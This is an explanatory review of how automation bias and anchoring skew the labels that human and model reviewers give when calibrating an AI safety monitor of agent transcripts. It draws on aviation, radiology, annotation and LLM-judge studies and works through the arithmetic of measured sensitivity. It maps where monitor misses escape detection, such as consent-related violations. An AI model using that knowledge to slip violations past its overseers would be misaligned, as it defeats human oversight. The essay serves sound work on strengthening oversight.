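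### Experiments with flight simulators

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both errors in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their plane passed certain points on a map, and watched for gauges that entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenter told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

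Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, they handled more events correctly overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group, because the aid helped with the other events. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A reviewer who calls a monitor unreliable may therefore still follow it.

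Professional pilots made the same errors in an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. When the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared. So if a labelling team asks for a written reason with each label, an honest reviewer could cite evidence that isn't in the transcript. Adding a second person may not help much either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as prone to both errors as people working alone.

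### How a verdict directs attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, argued that both errors depend on how people allocate attention. It connected automation bias with complacency, in which people handling several tasks neglect to check the automated one. Automation bias and complacency affect experts as well as novices.

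Inattention explains omission errors fairly well, since people who rely on an aid to flag problems spend less effort looking for them. It explains commission errors less easily because the aid has already drawn attention to the case. The person may act without checking the other evidence, or may see it and give it too little weight. Highlighting the relevant lines of a transcript might help a reviewer who hasn't looked at them, but it would do little for one who has and sided with the monitor anyway.

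Radiology provides some direct evidence, because researchers can track where a reader looks. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 with AI against 0.47 without. This small change probably explains only part of the drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

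The same shift in attention can be useful. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced an eye-tracking study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate. They spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. That is efficient when the tumour is in a flagged area, but it can lead radiologists to miss one elsewhere. A monitor that highlights one command in a 300-step session would probably affect a reviewer similarly.

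### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affect accuracy. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

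| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong and almost none when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. If these rates held across the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time and the very experienced group about 71%. The supposed AI was right on 70%, so even the very experienced group was barely more accurate than the AI.

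The experiment had no readings without AI, a limitation noted in Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the errors would have happened anyway, especially if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were difficult. The drop from 80% to 20% is therefore an upper estimate of the harm from bad advice.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists' decisions with and without AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw "normal" or "abnormal" results that they believed came from an AI program, but one of the researchers had chosen them. These results were wrong for 12 patients, four with cancer and eight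 without.

The researchers also varied what the radiologists believed would happen to the AI results. In one session they told the radiologists that the results would be deleted, and in two others that the results would be kept. In the last session, a box marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". One radiologist guessed that the researchers were studying the readers' behaviour, so the analysis covers only the other five.

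| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "normal" | Unneeded scans when the AI result was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong results clearly changed decisions that the same radiologists had made correctly on their own. The effect of keeping the results is much less certain. It was statistically significant only for unneeded scans, where the difference was about two of 40 decisions. The box session always came last, so practice could explain its lower miss rate.

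Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were less willing to contradict the AI when the disagreement would be recorded, perhaps because agreeing seemed legally safer. If so, this is a problem for monitor developers, because a calibration set records every disagreement, and reviewers who expect to have to defend their disagreements may disagree less often.

### What makes deference stronger or weaker

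Experience seems to protect people better against commission errors than against omission errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of brain scans as normal when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times, though each group made just 30 readings. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had a median of 14 years' experience, yet they missed many more cancers when the AI also missed them. Expertise may help someone reject a false mark but help less when nothing prompts a closer look. Experience is also harder to define for transcripts, since a security expert may know nothing about the project an agent was working on.

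Reviewers are more likely to accept a wrong verdict when their workload is heavy, because complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. Uncertainty about a case probably has the same effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which radiologists relied more on computer-aided detection when they were unsure of their own decision. It also cites evidence that readers who saw the computer's marks from the start worked faster and missed more.

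Early reliability is a plausible cause, but it has less direct support. A run of correct verdicts gives people a reason to stop checking, and Dratsch and colleagues began their study with ten correct verdicts. They had no group that saw errors from the start, so nobody can say how much those ten contributed.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that explaining an AI's suggestions did little to stop radiologists from following wrong ones. In their experiment, 92 radiologists each read 15 mammograms with AI suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong. Some could open a heatmap of the areas that supposedly led to the suggestion, and some could also see numerical details such as tissue density. Others first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Radiologists in every group followed both right and wrong suggestions, and the videos also made little difference.

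An explanation for a wrong suggestion can direct people's attention to the wrong place, and a sophisticated one can make them confident without checking it. A monitor's written reasoning can mislead reviewers in the same ways. Claude Code's auto mode classifier never sees the agent's own prose, so it can't be swayed by it, but a reviewer who reads the monitor's argument before the transcript has no similar protection.

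Evidence on whether warnings and training reduce automation bias is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about this bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's biases. But *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, describes a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not significantly reduce over-reliance and made students ignore correct recommendations more often. A labelling team should not treat a fall in agreement with automated verdicts after training as proof of better labels, because reviewers may be rejecting correct verdicts out of general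 suspicion.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. What people feel accountable for may matter more than whether they are held accountable. Reviewers have a reason to read closely if they expect an audit of wrong labels, but a rule that they must justify each disagreement with the monitor gives them a reason to agree.

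### Algorithm aversion and the teachers' experiment

People also reject correct automated advice, especially after they have seen the system make a mistake. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues attribute it partly to professionals' sense of status and autonomy, and partly to not having the means to interpret the advice. Aversion distorts labels in the opposite direction from automation bias, because each correct verdict that a reviewer rejects is recorded as the monitor's error.

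A queue of flagged cases could easily produce aversion. In the running example, two in three flags are false alarms, so a careful reviewer would usually disagree with the monitor and might start to dismiss flags too quickly. In most of the experiments above, by contrast, the automated advice was right at least 70% of the time. The monitor is right about 99.4% of the transcripts it passes, so a reviewer would rarely have reason to doubt it there. Deference is probably a greater danger among those transcripts than in the flagged queue.

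*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment comparing teachers' deference to an AI with their deference to a colleague. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

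When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

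A teacher who copied the 5 would have been 3 points off, and the average error was almost half that even with a human colleague's harsh mark. Goulas and colleagues had no group that graded without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of this error the suggestion caused. It does show that an AI label can increase the influence of a suggestion, though perhaps only modestly.

The teachers deferred to the AI grader even though they rated it below the human one and were, on average, slightly opposed to letting AI grade students' work. Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but this explanation is shaky. They attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, but also report that teachers thought it less able than the human in both scenarios.

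If a harsh mark is comparable to a "violation" verdict, reviewers should be especially likely to accept false alarms. The radiology evidence for this is mixed. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, false "abnormal" results led radiologists to order more unneeded scans. In Taib and colleagues' study, however, readers' specificity on healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

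The difference may arise because Taib and colleagues' system showed readers a suspicion score with each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy mammogram on which the scores were 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a monitor score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.6 might be reassured by the flag.

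### People who check answers from language models

Unlike radiologists, reviewers of AI transcripts often know less about the task than the system they are checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in this position in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants read a long answer from GPT-4, researched the question online and estimated the probability that each option was correct. To guide their research, half of them also received questions from GPT-4 that might expose a mistake in its answer.

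The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. Giving reviewers time to investigate is therefore an imperfect safeguard, because they may use it to find support for the verdict.

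An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had seemed more encouraging because it reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, those that ended in a wrong answer were longer, averaging 5.6 messages from the person compared with 4.5 for those that ended in a right answer. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but the result also fits a strategy in which people answer when they know and defer to the model when they don't. With this strategy, the person and model together can outperform either alone even if the person never detects a mistake by the model.

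The strategy would be particularly damaging in a calibration set, because the reviewer would label easy cases independently but repeat the monitor's verdict on hard ones, where the developer most needs a check. The data would not show which labels were independent. Reviewers would also find more of the cases hard as agents take on more specialised work.

People can also defer too little. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. The participants had apparently rejected some correct answers. Showing them arguments for both options raised their accuracy to 73%, still below the model's.

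### Better decisions, worse labels

A visible verdict often helps. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and the screen-reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The trial randomised about 106,000 women, so it is far stronger evidence than the small experiments on wrong suggestions. Sánchez cautions that those experiments do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Many of them also used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce.

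The Swedish result is a good argument for showing the verdict to a reviewer who must decide whether to stop an agent, but it doesn't justify doing so when the reviewer's labels will be used to measure the monitor. The trial could measure sensitivity because many cancers missed at screening were diagnosed before the women's next appointment, and those diagnoses did not depend on what the radiologist had seen on the screen. A monitor's developer usually has only the reviewer's label. If the verdict has influenced that label, the developer is partly comparing the monitor with itself. A review can serve both purposes if the reviewer records a first judgement before the verdict appears.

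A Swedish reading experiment shows how a decision can improve while the label becomes less independent. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms in pairs, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Half the women had cancer.

| Who flagged the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
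|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 84% | 67% | 75% |
| Radiologists with AI | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82% |

With AI, the radiologists made more correct decisions and needed 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21. Their sensitivity and specificity also moved towards the AI's. After the final discussion of flagged cases, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it. The AI would probably agree more closely with the readings made with its help than with those made without it. Part of the increase in agreement would come from more accurate readings and part from shared mistakes.

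When violations are rare, the most accurate labels can be useless for finding the violations a monitor missed. In the running example, the monitor passed 9,566 transcripts, 60 of which contain violations. A reviewer who accepts every "no violation" verdict misses all 60 but labels the other 99.4% of transcripts correctly. Suppose a second reviewer, who never sees the verdicts, catches 42 of the 60 violations but wrongly labels 95 harmless transcripts (1%) as violations. This reviewer makes 113 errors, almost twice as many as the first.

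Yet the first reviewer's labels include none of the monitor's misses. Even with perfect labels on the flagged transcripts, the developer would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 70%. If the developer used the second reviewer's labels unchanged, the 95 false violations would make the monitor look much worse than it is. But those labels narrow the search for the monitor's misses from 9,566 transcripts to 137, few enough for someone else to reread, and the 137 include 42 of the 60 missed violations.

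## How a suggested answer changes the label

A monitor's verdict can influence reviewers even if they don't trust the monitor, through anchoring, the pull of a first suggested answer on a later judgement, whatever the source of the suggestion. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimates as 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel obviously had no bearing on the question. Psychologists measure the effect with an anchoring index, the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. The index is 0 if the anchor has no influence and 1 if people copy it. Here it is 20/55, or about 0.36.

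A reviewer who sees a monitor's verdict is probably affected by both automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias involves some reliance on a machine, as when students stopped checking gauges because an aid usually reported what they showed. Anchoring can occur without that reliance, and a common explanation is that people start from the suggested value and stop adjusting too soon. A reviewer given a proposed label looks for a reason to change it instead of working out what happened, and an ambiguous transcript may offer no decisive reason. Telling reviewers that the monitor is unreliable may reduce their trust in it, but they still see its verdict and can anchor on it.

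### Correcting a machine's draft

Much of the early evidence comes from linguistics, where researchers often build data sets by pre-annotation, in which software drafts the labels and people correct them. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010), two annotators marked the part of speech of every word in 50 sentences without help. They later labelled the same sentences again by correcting drafts, half from a tagger that was 96.4% accurate and half from one that was 81.6% accurate.

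| | Accurate tagger's half: alone, then with drafts | Weak tagger's half: alone, then with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator | 98.4%, then 98.2% | 98.1%, then 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator | 94.1%, then 97.1% | 94.6%, then 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved when given good drafts, and the more accurate one got worse when given poor drafts. The changes are small, since a fall of 2.3 points is about 12 words. But the annotators had seen the sentences before, which should have made them more accurate the second time.

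The drafts also changed the kind of error. The more accurate annotator's mistakes were fairly random without drafts, but with the accurate tagger's drafts they tended to follow the tagger's bias toward marking past participles as adjectives. Both annotators felt they concentrated less when correcting drafts. They also worked much faster, which explains why the method is popular. Ten sentences took them about 2.5 minutes with drafts, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes without.

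*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured how much copied errors raise a system's score. Five trained students analysed the grammar of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student corrected an analysis that another student had written from scratch. Two more students corrected the output of parsers, which are programs that work out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. One corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and the other corrected the output of one called RBG. The researchers didn't tell the students whether a draft came from a person or a parser. They then scored both parsers against each of the three sets of corrected analyses.

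| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on the human key, but each beat the other by about four points on the key made from its own output. A developer comparing two monitors could therefore choose the wrong one if reviewers had made the labels from one monitor's verdicts. Each parser also scored higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key, apparently because the two shared some mistakes.

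The drafts made the keys somewhat worse, so the higher scores did not mean that students had found better analyses. The fifth student ranked the answers wherever the keys differed, without knowing where each had come from. The students acting as judges preferred the human key to Turbo's in 62% to 64% of the disagreements and to RBG's in 57% to 61%. Most of the decline in quality came from answers that only one parser had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same answer and a student had accepted it, the judges preferred the human alternative only 52% to 58% of the time.

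Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing people drafts only where several parsers agree. This is sensible for a team that wants good labels cheaply, but it works less well for a calibration set, because reviewers would see a unanimous wrong verdict on any violation that every monitor misses.

### Suggestions from language models

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing any of 20 themes that applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". One group worked without suggestions. Three other groups each saw GPT-4's labels in a different form: as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer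 form.

The researchers measured what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, in the group with pre-highlighted labels. At the usual threshold of three, agreement differed by at most six percentage points between displays, so disclosing that the suggestions came from AI can't have made much difference. Anchoring would be expected to produce this result, although people who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that a model had produced them.

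Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority's labels using F1, which is calculated as:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose, and recall, the share of the majority's labels that GPT-4 had suggested. Averaged across the themes, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when scored against labels from people who worked without suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same both times. In a repeat of the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

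The increase varied widely between themes. For trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while for discussion of life after the pandemic it stayed at 0.81. Suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared to be. The unassisted majority found four excerpts in which speakers had based their decisions on data, and the majority with text suggestions found 19. A developer could make the same kind of error when estimating how often agents break a rule, if the labels came from reviewers who had seen an automated verdict.

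Annotators who received suggestions took longer on average, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident in their answers, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they labeled independently of the suggestion. They were no more likely than annotators without suggestions to fail questions testing basic understanding of the task, so inattention alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

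Experts may be just as easily influenced. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interview transcripts. GPT-4's precision against the experts' labels averaged 44% when the experts worked alone and 71% when they had seen its suggestions, and its average recall rose from 58% to 80%. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions. The study had only four experts and four transcripts, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

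Other projects have found less influence. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 short texts. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing them. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) reports only a minor influence from automatic drafts in a project that labelled sentence meanings in detail. When annotators had drafts, about 65% of the final annotations were partly edited drafts and another 17.5% were new. A detailed draft with visible faults probably makes people engage with the text. A monitor's verdict of "no violation" gives them nothing to edit and is easier to accept unchanged.

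### Why high agreement proves little

Teams often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels. People who read a text separately and reach the same answer are most likely responding to something in the text, but if they have all seen the same suggestion, they may agree because of it. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 project in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a tagger's output. Some of this increase may be real improvement, as it was for Fort and Sagot's less accurate annotator, but we can't tell how much from the agreement figures.

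Suppose a monitor has given the wrong verdict on a set of difficult transcripts, and a reviewer who hadn't seen the verdicts would label 60% of the transcripts correctly. The table shows what happens if reviewers see the verdicts and each copies them half the time, independently of the others, and otherwise judges as before.

| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is right | 60% | 30% |
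| Two reviewers agree | 52% | 58% |
| The majority of five reviewers is right | 68% | 16% |

Agreement goes up slightly while accuracy halves. A majority vote normally cancels out individual mistakes, but here it makes the labels worse because most voters lean towards the same wrong answer. But if reviewers working alone would be right 90% of the time, the same amount of copying would reduce agreement from 82% to about 50%. A developer therefore can't rely on agreement to rise or to fall when reviewers start copying.

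A related limitation of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is that it can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because choosing themes is partly subjective and the excerpts had no established correct labels. People who had to consider 20 themes for every excerpt probably overlooked some that applied, and a model can catch such oversights. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, the model applied the label "vegetarian" to a remark in Italian that something didn't look vegetarian, after the annotators had missed it.

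The F1 scores also don't show whether the two models' suggestions led both groups of annotators to the same, better labels or led each group towards a different set of mistakes. If two models each scored 0.79 against the same true labels and their mistakes were unrelated, they would score roughly 0.62 against each other (0.79 × 0.79), which is the average F1 that Schroeder and colleagues found between Llama and GPT-4. Comparing the two groups' labels directly would give some indication, but only a task with known answers can show which labels are right.

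### Checking suggestions against known answers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, for which experts had already established the right answers. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (Scope 3 is a category of emissions), which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers chose the suggested values themselves so that they could control the errors.

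They also randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which had four wrong suggestions and three correct ones. Participants answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with 57% for rejecting every suggestion and 43% for accepting every one.

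People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones but also more of the right ones, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. The difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. In a calibration set, both changes would bring the labels closer to the suggestions, so they would not cancel out. Making reviewers justify each disagreement with a monitor could have the same effect.

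Errors in the first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on later answers. This counts against the idea that a good or bad start determines how much people rely on a system, although three suggestions may be too few to create a strong impression. The bonus also made little difference, but it was small and most participants had no realistic chance of winning it.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall than sceptics, who wrongly rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Scepticism was also especially useful in this task because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Nearly every verdict is right among the transcripts a monitor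 passes, so a sceptical reviewer's extra false alarms there could easily outnumber the extra violations they find.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of errors in which the researchers had altered the digits, about 77% of those in which the value came from the wrong year or scope, and only 31% of those that broke the task's written definitions, which participants had to understand rather than look up in the table. On another table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Difficulty must therefore account for some of the mistakes. Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so they could not measure how many errors people would have made on their own.

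If the pattern carries over to monitoring, reviewers should be fairly good at noticing that a monitor has cited a command the agent never ran, but much worse at noticing that it has misapplied the policy on what a user's consent covers. That would be a serious weakness, because most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode involved consent. Timing data might not reveal the problem, because participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on those with right ones.

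### Would a second model be a cleaner reviewer?

A model doesn't tire, but in many systems it reads an earlier model's answer, which a developer can leave out of the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect on 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had sorted the cases into three classes, and an older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to classify these again, with and without information about the earlier attempt.

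GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors (21.6%) when it saw only the case and 25 (11.3%) when it also saw the earlier wrong label. That is 48% fewer corrections, though a drop of only about ten percentage points. Describing the case as a revision didn't by itself reduce corrections, so the label is the likely cause. But the prompt also included an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the label's effect.

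The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each of the 219 cases that the older classifier had got right, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. It had judged 167 of these cases correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong label in 17 of them. Asking it to reason step by step did not clearly help. Warning it to disregard the earlier information prevented the fall in accuracy on this task, but didn't help in a separate test with numerical scores.

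The study's largest experiment involved eight models and 192,000 attempted evaluations of 20 texts. When the prompt included a random earlier score below the pass mark, seven of the models gave lower scores on average. In a closer test of GPT-4.1, however, an earlier score of 1 had much the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have been responding to the fact that the text had failed before, rather than anchoring on the number itself.

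How strongly a model follows an anchor seems to depend on what it already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found a median anchoring index of 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Following the anchor was arguably reasonable for the invented quantities, because the model had no other information about them. A model reviewer might therefore ignore a wrong verdict on an obvious case but copy one on a case it cannot judge. The human index is about 0.49. An older experiment, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), found an average of about 0.45 for GPT-4, against 0.61 in a comparable study of people.

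Hiding the verdict prevents anchoring but doesn't make the second model's errors independent. Even when GPT-4.1 had not seen the older classifier's wrong label, it gave the same wrong answer in 66% of the 222 cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured this kind of overlap by comparing three language models with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. None of the models saw another's answers. On Jev's 84 most confident mistakes, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. For a similar model from another company, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Using more expensive language models made little difference to the overlap with Jev and only a modest difference for the other model.

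Some of these mistakes may be disputed human labels. Among items rated by several people, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The models were also grading essays, answers and conversations rather than looking for violations in agents' transcripts. Still, the results suggest that a second model is least useful where a monitor is confidently wrong. If a monitor gives a disguised violation a score close to zero, another model may well pass it too, and the developer would record two matching verdicts instead of a missed violation.

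## How reviewer errors change a monitor's measured accuracy

A monitor's measured sensitivity is the share of transcripts labelled "violation" that it flagged. Reviewer errors can make this figure higher or lower than the true sensitivity, depending mainly on whether the reviewer and the monitor tend to be wrong about the same transcripts.

In the running example, the monitor flags 140 of the 200 violations and 294 of the 9,800 harmless transcripts, so its true sensitivity is 70%, its specificity 97% and its precision 32%. Suppose a reviewer labels all 10,000 transcripts, catching 80% of the violations and correctly passing 99% of the harmless ones. The simplified models below, made for this example, hold the reviewer's error rates fixed, although real rates change with fatigue and with the rarity of violations.

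### Errors unrelated to the monitor's verdict

If the reviewer never sees the verdict and makes mistakes for unrelated reasons, the labels come out as follows.

| | Labelled "violation" | Labelled "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, flagged | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Violation, passed | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Harmless, flagged | 3 | 291 | 294 |
| Harmless, passed | 95 | 9,411 | 9,506 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

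The monitor flagged 115 of the 258 transcripts labelled "violation", so its measured sensitivity is 45%. The reviewer's 98 false alarms cause the whole drop. The monitor correctly passed 95 of them, but the developer counts those 95 as misses.

Let *s* and *c* be the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, *a* and *b* the reviewer's, and *π* the prevalence. Then:

measured sensitivity = [*πsa* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)] / [*πa* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *b*)]

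The monitor's measured detection rate is a weighted average over the transcripts labeled "violation". About 62% of those labels are right, and the monitor flags 70% of those transcripts. The other 38% are wrong, and the monitor flags only 3% of those transcripts.

A reviewer's misses don't change the monitor's measured recall if they remove flagged and unflagged violations in equal proportion. A reviewer who caught 80% of violations and never raised a false alarm would produce 160 "violation" labels. The monitor would have flagged 112 of them, so its measured recall would still be 70%. Its measured precision would fall from 32% to 26%, because the reviewer would label 28 of its correct flags as harmless. Measured prevalence would fall from 2% to 1.6%.

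Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often have to judge a new test against an imperfect reference standard, an older test that also makes mistakes. In *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derived the general result that when the two tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is never too high and is correct only if the reference standard has no false positives.

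A reviewer specificity of 99% is far too low for violations this rare. To keep the monitor's measured sensitivity within five percentage points of the truth, the reviewer could mislabel no more than about one harmless transcript in 760. The error grows as violations become rarer. With the same reviewer, measured sensitivity would be 63% if violations made up 10% of transcripts, and 8% if they made up 0.1%.

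Specificity barely changes, because the 40 violations the reviewer misses are a small fraction of the more than 9,700 "harmless" labels. The developer would measure it at 96.7%. Medical studies show a similar imbalance. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence that the reference standard affects measured accuracy, and that biases are generally stronger for sensitivity than specificity.

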